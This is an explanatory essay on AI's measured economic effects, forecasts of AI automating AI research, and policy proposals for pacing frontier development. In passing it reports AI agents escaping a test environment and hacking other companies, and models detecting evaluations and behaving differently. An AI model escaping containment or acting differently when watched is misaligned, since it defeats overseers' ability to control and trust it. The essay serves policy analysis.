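Software is a better test because researchers can measure programmers' output at several stages. According to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, while software releases rose by only 30 per cent and downloads did not rise to match.

Slow steps could account for this whole gap. By the formula for a project with slow steps, if writing code took 36 per cent of the time needed for a release and AI made it 2.8 times as fast, the whole project would go 1.3 times as fast. The remaining 64 per cent would be work such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code and fixing faults. A share of 36 per cent for writing code is plausible.

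But the extra code may also be worth less, because AI agents can write longer programs than a job needs. Better review tools would lead to many more releases in a team held back by slow reviews, but they would help much less in a team whose AI writes needlessly long programs.

The download figures suggest that demand limits the benefits of faster programming. People have only so much time to try new apps, and many new releases compete with software that already does the job. More software therefore benefits users mainly if it is better or serves an unmet need.

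### Building data centres and using AI

In national statistics, data centre construction is easy to confuse with gains from using AI. Building many data centres raises a country's GDP during construction, as building warehouses would, even if nobody becomes more productive. Jason Furman, a former chair of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, separated the two in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026).

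Furman estimates that data-centre construction has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent. The gain is small relative to the investment because most of the money goes on imports. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and $7 billion of that pays for imported chips, the project directly adds only $3 billion to American output. Furman puts the total gain at about 0.6 per cent when he includes the accompanying stock market boom. He calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

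Economists at the Federal Reserve reach a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They find that AI has had small effects on national productivity growth, and that most of the pickup in that growth came before generative AI spread. Most companies still use AI lightly or not at all. AI's clearest effects are on investment and on the prices of memory chips and other inputs, which data centres have driven up. The economists finished most of their analysis in June 2026, so they could have missed gains from newer models.

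The information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres, looks different. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives these figures for growth in output per worker:

| | Information sector | Whole US economy |
|---|---|---|
| Average year, 2010–2026 | 7.68% | 1.22% |
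| Second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 13.70% | 2.17% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 6.02 | 0.95 |

Only 1.8 per cent of American employees work in the sector, but each produces about four times as much as the average worker, so it makes up roughly 7 per cent of output. An extra 6 percentage points of growth there would add about 0.4 points to the national figure. On this rough calculation, the sector could account for almost half of the recent rise in national productivity growth.

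It is less clear that using AI caused the jump. Output per worker also rises when each worker has more equipment, and a data centre needs few staff for its many expensive chips. Companies that develop AI models also make up a noticeable part of the software industry, according to Carollo and colleagues. Some of the growth therefore probably comes from *selling* AI. Separate figures for broadcasters and publishers, which mostly buy AI, would be better evidence of how AI affects the companies that use it.

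### The usual delay, and whether it is over

Computers, like electricity, took decades to raise productivity. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth rose in the mid-1990s from about 1.5 per cent a year to nearly 3 per cent, then slowed again about a decade later.

The way statisticians measure output can make the delay look worse. Suppose a company's 100 employees make 100 units a month. Ten of them then spend a year redesigning its work around AI, so output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10 per cent, although those ten are building something valuable. When they return to their usual jobs, the company makes 120 units a month. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, but the real gain over the original level is 20 per cent. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel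 Rock and Chad Syverson call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve.

Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that the United States was moving from the investment phase to the "harvest" phase. Revised statistics showed that employers added far fewer jobs in 2025 than first reported, while output kept growing. He estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent that year, nearly twice its average over the previous decade.

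Productivity growth has risen, but gains from earlier investment in AI are only one possible explanation. If growth picked up before most companies used generative AI, as Carollo and colleagues find, something else must have started it. The J-curve is also hard to test with national figures, because it is consistent with both slow growth, while companies invest in AI, and fast growth, once they benefit from it. A stronger test would compare similar companies that reorganised around AI at different times. If Brynjolfsson is right, productivity should have dipped first at the companies that started earlier, and they should now be pulling ahead of the others.

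### Bottlenecks or slow adoption?

If bottlenecks limit the effect of AI, gains should shrink as work moves towards a finished product, and unfinished work should pile up before the slowest step. The largest gains should come in fields where a computer can check the result. The evidence from mathematics, science and software fits this pattern well, and the small effect on national productivity is consistent with it.

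Slow adoption could also produce much of this pattern. A software team may write more code within a week of getting a new AI tool but take a year to change how it reviews and releases programs. The growing backlogs in science are somewhat better evidence for bottlenecks because they suggest that ideas are already arriving faster than laboratories can test them, though some of those ideas may not be worth testing.

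If the main problem is slow adoption, releases should start to catch up with coding over the next few years as teams reorganise, even if AI gets no better. If the main problem is a bottleneck, the gap will last until someone automates the slow step or pays for more of it. For science, the most useful measure would be the number of hypotheses laboratories test each year. If that number stays flat while backlogs keep growing, better AI for generating ideas will do little to speed up discovery.

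## When might the speed-up become noticeable?

The speed-up will probably be obvious in AI research years before it shows in economic statistics. Since METR published its findings about Anthropic, several forecasters have come to expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. Economists who answered a survey some months earlier expected US growth to stay close to normal until 2030. Both groups could be right, because a rise in productivity growth has to be large or long-lasting before anyone can tell it apart from ordinary fluctuations.

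The table orders the main forecasts by the event they date. The November figures come from the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, at the AI Futures Project. The group also produced *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over its own development. Ord gives the spring figures in his essay for Forethought, and Swedroe, in *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, reports the survey in the last row.

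| What the forecast is about | Forecaster | Date of forecast | Median | Range or probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research | Kokotajlo | August 2026 | End of 2028 | – |
| AI takes over AI research | Lifland, Kokotajlo and coauthors | November 2026 | 2027 | – |
| AI matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks | Kokotajlo | Spring 2026 | 2030 | 80% interval: 2027 to after 2050 |
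| AI matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks | Lifland, Kokotajlo and coauthors | November 2026 | – | 35–65% before 2028 |
| AI does all remote work | Erdil | By spring 2026 | 2045 | – |
| Technological progress doubles its pace | Ord | Spring 2026 | 2038 | 80% interval: 3 to 100 years |
| US GDP growth | Economists and other experts | October 2025 to February 2026 | 2.5% a year | – |

Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their dates because of METR's study. Ord and Erdil gave their figures before the study, so those figures don't show how it would affect their views.

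### When AI takes over AI research

The AI Futures Project expects the speed-up to become noticeable when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. It also forecasts an easier milestone, the automated coder, when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

The group has moved its dates both later and earlier. In January 2026, it expected AI to code autonomously only in the early 2030s, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

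The group's simplest method, from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), starts with how much faster engineers write code with AI. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times. On those estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. A doubling time of seven months would push it back to early 2029.

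Then came METR's study. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November. They tried several ways of working out what would follow:

| Method | AI takes over AI research |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
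| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit of each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they draw heavily on the same few months of data from one company. The earliest date is also the least reliable. When something happens that was very unlikely under a model, the model may be wrong, and the few runs that match what happened are then a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

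The measurement may also be wrong. The low end of METR's range for the overall acceleration is 1.3 times, which would put AI's contribution at about 1.2 times. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), Todd reported that an AI Futures model with Kokotajlo's settings put the start of an intelligence explosion about two years after AI's contribution reached 1.2 times. If the low figure is right, the model's date would be closer to the end of 2028 than the start of 2027.

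Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Christiano also expects very rapid progress very soon. Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI takes over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, but would be surprised if AI had not come close to doing so by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's study, and that much of what it found was already clear from Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements.

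The companies' own dates are less precise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company had an internal goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI said more recently that AI could produce many advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", but it gave no probability, so that date cannot serve as a median.

The AI Futures Project's recent forecast dates all assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. A pause, or a law that delays the training of new models, would make the actual dates later without showing that the forecasts were wrong.

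### When AI matches the best experts

Kokotajlo's spring forecast shows why a single year can mislead. He considered 2028 the most likely year for AI that matches top experts, but gave it only a 27 per cent chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 24 per cent chance that it would arrive after January 2037. The distribution has a long tail towards later dates because many things could stall progress, but few could bring the date forward by more than a year or two.

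In August, Kokotajlo gave a 23 per cent chance of such AI by the end of 2027, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's update. By November, each of the new forecast's authors gave at least 35 per cent. Estimates that changed this much in three months could easily change again, in either direction.

Erdil's median of 2045 is for the full automation of remote work, which requires AI to do every remote job rather than beat experts at most tasks. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, gave 2032 for AI that learns any office job as easily as a person does. AI researchers as a group have been even less certain. In large surveys in 2022 and 2023, their combined 80 per cent interval ran from years to centuries for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

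### When technology as a whole speeds up

Ord's forecast comes closest to answering when technological progress will speed up. His interval runs from about 2029 to about 2126, with a 10 per cent chance each of an earlier or later date. He gives about a one in five chance that it happens within five years. He treats the width of this range as a reason to plan for both early and late dates.

A median in the late 2030s is compatible with AI taking over AI research much sooner. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. Because AI has so far spread faster than the PC, he suggests ten years as a rough median. On that estimate, if AI became that useful in 2028, it would be in use throughout the economy by about 2038. Science could speed up earlier, since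 a laboratory can adopt AI before most offices do. Davidson and colleagues' simulation reaches a singularity within six years of full automation of software research, though slow experiments could still hold scientific progress back.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told finance officials in October 2026 to expect science as a whole to speed up "in the coming years", according to Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026). He did not say by how much.

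### When GDP growth changes

Most economic forecasts show almost no change this decade. According to *AI's phony war?* (Faster, Please!), the US Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both projected in April 2026 that growth would be less than 2 per cent a year for the next ten years.

The 2.5 per cent figure comes from a survey by researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities, who asked what would happen if AI improved slowly, moderately or rapidly by 2030. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and 401 members of the public. Klement reports in *How fast is AI going to develop?* that moderate progress added only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to their growth forecasts. Even with rapid progress, only people in the AI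 industry expected growth of more than 4 per cent a year.

The economists' forecasts are low even though, according to Swedroe, 61 per cent of them expected moderate or rapid progress in AI. They think even very capable AI will take time to change the economy. The survey ended in February, before AI's big results in mathematics and before METR's study, but neither provides much evidence about how fast companies adopt AI. In October, EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reported that the institute had again found that about 80 per cent of each group it asked expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like 2026.

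Clark's $44 trillion would require GDP to grow about 10 per cent a year from just over $30 trillion in 2026. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which GDP in 2030 is 32 per cent higher than without AI, implies roughly the same figure. They attach no probability to that scenario, so neither figure is a forecast. When they asked 10,980 US adults what AI would be able to do and how widely people would use it, the median answers implied a GDP about 8 per cent higher by 2030.

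Some forecasters have bet money on much faster growth. According to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), MacAskill and Patel will win $80,000 if, by the end of 2033, US GDP per person rises at least 15 per cent above its previous peak within one year, and lose $20,000 if it doesn't. The economist Benjamin Moll took the other side, with Hanson's support. At these odds, MacAskill and Patel can expect to make money on average if their chance of winning is above 20 per cent. But they would lose even if growth tripled to 6 per cent a year, which would be an enormous change.

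### One formula, two answers

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise total factor productivity by 0.66 per cent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect 6.8 per cent. Both forecasts date from 2024 and use the same formula, which MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out:

TFP gain = share of the economy in tasks AI can affect × share of those tasks worth doing with AI × average cost saving × labour's share of costs

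With Acemoglu's inputs, $20 of every $100 of output comes from tasks that AI can affect. Using AI is worthwhile for $4.60 of that, of which $2.46 is labour costs. AI saves 27 per cent of those labour costs, or 66 cents. The last column of the table shows how the gain grows when Aghion and Bunel's inputs replace Acemoglu's one at a time.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Gain after this change |
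|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of them worth doing with AI | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

The first two inputs together account for a factor of 6.5 in the tenfold gap. Both depend on AI's capabilities and price, which have changed a great deal since 2024. If the price of a given quality of AI keeps falling about tenfold a year, far more than 23 per cent of the affected tasks should become worth automating within a decade. Acemoglu's inputs therefore look low for the mid-2030s, although slow adoption could still keep the actual gain small.

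The formula gives a one-off gain, so growth returns to its earlier rate once companies have made the savings. It values each task at its present share of the economy, so it leaves out new products and new kinds of work. It also leaves out AI's effect on research, which is the basis of the argument for accelerating growth.

Korinek and colleagues approximate their full model with a similar formula. Even with their extreme inputs (50, 60, 80 and 60 per cent), it gives a TFP gain of only about 14 per cent over six years. The full model includes research, but that adds well under 1 per cent to labour productivity by 2030 because physical tasks limit research. They call this a probable lower bound, since the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. The model also omits rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030.

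### Whose forecasts have been right?

Forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities but correctly predicted its small economic effect so far. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as the progress they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

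The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054, but OpenAI released its model's proof for one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Todd had also predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September.

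This record is a good reason to take early dates for AI research seriously. It is weaker evidence about GDP, because most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect by now, and there has been none.

### What interest rates can tell us

Bond prices also provide a forecast. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so an expected boom should raise long-term interest rates today. In a textbook model, the interest rate after inflation equals people's impatience, say 1 per cent a year, plus the growth they expect. Expected growth of 2 per cent therefore gives a rate of 3 per cent, and expected growth of 10 per cent gives a rate of 11 per cent.

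Suppose investors expect ten years of ordinary growth, followed by either 20 more ordinary years or 20 years of growth at 10 per cent. The same model gives these rates for a 30-year bond:

| Chance investors give to the boom | Interest rate after inflation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

A 10 per cent chance of a boom hardly affects long-term rates because investors value a bond mostly for the futures in which they stay relatively poor and need the money. Long-term rates of around 3 per cent would therefore be good evidence that investors don't confidently expect a boom, but not that they rule one out. Government deficits or heavy borrowing to build data centres could also move rates by 0.3 points. And investors may be as mistaken about AI as the superforecasters were.

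### How long it would take to be sure

Productivity growth jumps around from year to year, so one good year proves little. Averaging over more years reduces the noise in proportion to the square root of their number. A common test asks for a rise of at least two standard errors, which takes:

years needed = (2 × typical yearly variation ÷ rise in growth)²

If growth typically varies by 1.5 percentage points from year to year, a rise from 1 to 2 per cent takes nine years to become noticeable, calculated as (2 × 1.5 ÷ 1)². The 1.5 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it.

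| Rise in yearly growth (points) | Example | Years if variation is 1 point | 1.5 points | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | Acemoglu | about 800 | about 1,800 | about 3,300 |
| 0.51 | Korinek and colleagues, middle scenario | 15 | 35 | 62 |
| 0.68 | Aghion and Bunel | 9 | 19 | 35 |
| 1 | Growth rises from 1% to 2% | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| 2.1 | Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 1 | 2 | 4 |
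| 9 | Growth jumps from 1% to 10% | first year | first year | first year |

With variation of 1.5 points, the gains that Aghion and Bunel expect over ten years would be complete long before national statistics could confirm them, and the gains that Acemoglu expects would never be visible in those statistics.

Even nine years is optimistic for detecting a one-point rise. By then, the rise would have only an even chance of passing the test, because random variation in growth is as likely to hide it as to exaggerate it. It would take about 18 years to have a four in five chance. The calculation also assumes that economists know the old growth rate exactly. If they estimate it from the previous 20 years, the nine-year wait becomes 16 years. Passing the test would show that growth had risen, but it wouldn't show that AI was the cause.

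Accelerating growth would leave much less time between the first clear sign and dramatic change. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year and twice as much each year after that. If growth normally varies by 1.5 points, the extra growth first stands out in the sixth year, at 3.2 points, and reaches 12.8 points two years later. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, almost all the difference between modest and extreme change appears after 2027, so the GDP figures for 2027 could look ordinary even if the extreme scenario were under way.

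The price of renting AI chips might give an earlier warning. It normally falls by about 30 per cent a year as chips improve, but in spring 2026 Todd reported that it had risen by 30 per cent in four months. If AI could do most office work, companies would bid for chips until running an AI worker cost nearly as much as hiring a person. Todd puts a typical US office wage at about $50 an hour, while renting an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost about $2. A shortage of chips could also push the price up for a while, so a rise would be a stronger sign if it continued as new factories and data centres opened.

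## How would one prepare for a speed-up within a few years?

If research speeds up sharply before about 2030, today's officials and executives will mostly still be in charge, working under today's laws or ones that legislators are already drafting. They could settle some questions in advance, and they might be able to slow the speed-up. They could also prepare for its economic effects, since workers may need income support long before economists agree on why they need it.

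### Twenty minutes to answer Khrushchev

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main reason for acting beforehand is that technology could speed up much more than human decision-making. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. In their scenario, the United States starts the Manhattan Project in October 1926 and drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a 24-hour deadline would have led to a very different and much riskier course.

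A fast decade could bring many such decisions close together. Governments might have to respond to a new biological weapon while deciding who may own materials mined in space and whether some AI systems deserve legal rights. But parliaments would still meet on their usual schedules, and people would still need time to understand the choices.

The comparison is probably too harsh for weapons that need factories and long tests, because the bottlenecks that delay new medicines would also delay these weapons. It fits cyberattacks better, since attackers face few such delays while a hospital may take months to repair its software.

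### What can wait for better AI

AI that can invent things faster could also help governments decide faster, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this as a reason to put off preparing for some problems. They see little point in hiring more people to search for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better, and they think most preparation for nanotechnology can wait.

They think preventing a seizure of power cannot wait. A small group might use moderately advanced AI to take over a government or an AI company. The group would then control the more advanced systems that came later, so nobody else could use them to remove it.

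Some agreements are also easier to reach while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence, one with an 80 per cent chance of winning and the other with 20 per cent, and the winner takes everything. Suppose also that four times the resources make a country only twice as well off. If having everything is worth 100, a deal that splits resources 80 to 20 is worth about 89 to the favourite and 45 to the other country. Without the deal, their chances are worth only 80 and 20, so both should sign. But once the favourite has won, keeping the deal leaves it 11 points worse off than taking everything.

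This is a good argument for negotiating early, but it doesn't show that the winner would keep its word. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such promises credible is very hard. Their proposal to spread data centres and chip production across several democratic countries would make promises more credible, because a country that broke them could lose access to equipment it needed.

Some delays would remain even with excellent AI advice. A treaty can take years to negotiate. A US president elected in November 2028 will serve until January 2033, so voters may choose who handles the acceleration before they know it is happening.

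Acting early risks writing rules for a technology that nobody understands yet. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared the following year. The case for early action is strongest where waiting could make a loss permanent, as with a seizure of power. It is much weaker for detailed laws about conscious machines, a subject on which MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves mainly recommend research.

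### Preparations that could start now

Many of MacAskill and Moorhouse's suggestions involve ordinary administrative work. When they wrote in March 2025, British and American civil servants in sensitive departments could not easily use the best AI models. Governments could change their purchasing rules, negotiate confidentiality agreements with developers and train staff before a crisis. AI companies could decide how their systems should behave in unusual situations, such as when a president gives an AI system an order that may violate the constitution.

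They also suggest agreeing on a sign that the acceleration has begun, such as AI doing half of the work of machine learning researchers. Otherwise, each advance might look too small to justify a response. That share is hard to measure. Even METR's staff disagreed about some of Anthropic's internal data, so a government would need similar access and a rule for settling disputes.

Researchers have influence that may not last. MacAskill and Moorhouse proposed that researchers organise and refuse to work for companies or governments that crossed agreed lines, but this threat will have little effect once AI can do their jobs.

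One of their suggestions is less convincing now. They argued that faster progress in algorithms before AI took over the research could make the later acceleration gentler, because AI would have fewer improvements left to find. But research at Anthropic is already moving about twice as fast as before, so speeding up further could leave less time to prepare.

### Laws and promises that already exist

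Existing laws mostly require AI companies to assess and disclose risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours.

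The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to reduce serious risks. The European Commission can fine developers or, as a last resort, order them to withdraw a model from the European market. But the Act mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe, so it may not apply to a model that an American company uses only for its own research.

Companies can follow such laws without changing much. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy for its own decisions. He worries that companies could game risk reports in the same way.

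Companies' voluntary promises go further on paper. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. In September 2026, leaders of those four companies, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They agreed to monitor their models, check their controls internally, hire external auditors and report to an independent board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and leaves open who picks the auditors.

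Less is in place between governments. According to Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the United States has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Older treaties cover some of the technologies that AI might advance. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 stops countries from claiming territory in space, but it does not settle who owns what they mine there. None of these laws or agreements limits how quickly a company may improve its AI.

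### A request for brakes

Employees of AI companies made the most widely supported proposal of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. A week later, employees of several developers published the proposal in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers included senior executives, and Willison (2026) later put their number at 1,324.

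Employees at the biggest AI companies wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). They were asking for the ability to slow down if necessary. Dean Ball, who signed the request, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

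The proposal doesn't say what would trigger a slowdown or who would enforce it, which probably made it easier to sign. But companies that agree they need a way to slow down may disagree about when to use it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that every company might prefer that they all slow down, yet each gains an advantage by continuing while the others wait. The most useful tool would therefore let companies check that their rivals have slowed down.

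### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a more specific plan on 30 November. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, it calls for a new law that would apply only to companies developing the most advanced models. They would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, submit to outside tests and give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. The government could block models that posed an unacceptable risk.

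The plan would also limit how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI. After finishing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. A government agency could extend the wait, or stop a company from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability until safety had improved enough. Amodei doesn't say what those levels should be.

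A fixed wait has a larger effect when AI development is faster. The table shows how many generations of AI would fit into a year if all work on the next model stopped during the wait.

| Wait after each model | If a generation otherwise takes 3 months | 1 month | 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 12 | 52 |
| 14 days | 3.5 | 8.2 | 17 |
| 60 days | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| 90 days | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

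A 90-day wait would limit AI to about four generations a year, however fast it became. Progress could still speed up if each generation brought a bigger improvement than the last, as in Ord's model. A company could also keep working with its previous model during the wait, so the real delay would be shorter than the table implies.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this absurdly short. He assumes that six more generations might be enough to reach a critical level once AI can fully improve itself. On that assumption, Anthropic's six waits would add 12 weeks, too little to be useful. Six waits of 60 to 90 days under the proposed law would add a useful 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the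 risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

A company might avoid the wait by training a series of models, each only slightly better than the last. The law could prevent this by requiring every new model to be compared with the last one that completed a wait. It would be harder to stop a company from secretly using a model internally. Evaluators could look for this, but Mowshowitz reports that companies haven't given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

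The plan also has to become law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects President Trump to veto any regulation they pass. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful that Republicans will cooperate (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

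### OpenAI's limits on loss

In the post that published its record of pretraining loss, OpenAI proposed using loss to decide when developers should stop and check. It expects new and unpredictable abilities when loss falls to about 0.68–0.70. Companies would agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI better. For example, reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to find out what it is doing, so they might first need a replacement.

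Loss has two practical advantages over most tests of ability. Developers can measure it without giving the model a task, which matters because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently. Developers can also often predict loss from smaller training runs, so before spending months training a model, they could tell that it was likely to cross the limit.

The limit would be easy to get around if it used loss alone. A company could stop at a pretraining loss of 0.71 and then make its model far more capable by teaching it to reason for longer, which doesn't lower pretraining loss. OpenAI acknowledges this. It also acknowledges that companies use different test data, so equal losses may not mean equally capable models. OpenAI proposes an industry standard but doesn't name anyone to enforce it, so a single company that refused to join could defeat the standard.

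### Who would benefit from slowing down?

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out smaller ones. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that a large developer with one family of models can easily afford the fixed cost of assessments and audits, but companies that make many small, customised models cannot.

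Amodei's plan partly addresses this objection by exempting companies that don't develop the most advanced models. The waiting period would also hold back the leading companies most, since it applies to models more advanced than existing ones. The objection is stronger for audits and licensed testing, which could discourage a start-up from trying to catch up. Legislators could test Amodei's sincerity by having the government pay for a new company's first audits.

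Some critics fear that large companies will use weak federal rules to escape stricter ones. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) warned in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* that a law written to suit the industry could replace stronger state laws. Amodei now says that states should remain free to go further and that following the rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

Others object to any slowdown short of a ban. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he thinks companies can build AI safely. A ban would give more protection if every country obeyed it, but it would need even more trust and inspection than a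 waiting period.

China makes any agreement harder. Amodei wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety while restricting its access to chips. Chinese critics suspect that American calls for a slowdown are meant to stop China from catching up, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026). The two policies are compatible, since a larger American lead would make it safer for American companies to wait, but each new chip restriction gives China less reason to trust an agreement.

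Delay would also mean that some people die before a cure arrives. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If waiting three months also delayed medicines that would prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, about 150,000 more people would die. On a simple count of lives, the wait would be worth it if it lowered the chance of everyone dying in a disaster by at least 1 in 55,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, and a delay could increase the risk if it put a less careful developer in the lead. People could keep using existing models during the wait, and most drug trials would continue, so the number of extra deaths might be much lower.

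One proposal, from an article in Observer, is to slow the release of new models instead of their development. This would protect the public from untested products, but it would do little about AI speeding up AI research, which happens inside companies before release. It would also keep useful models from the public while their developers continued to benefit from them.

### Income support that starts automatically

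Economic protection needs to work even if nobody manages to slow AI down. Congress can act quickly in an emergency, but rushed aid may be poorly targeted. In March 2020, many states' old computer systems could not easily calculate a percentage of each worker's former wage. Congress therefore added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, and many people received more than they had earned at work. Governments could upgrade these systems before the next emergency.

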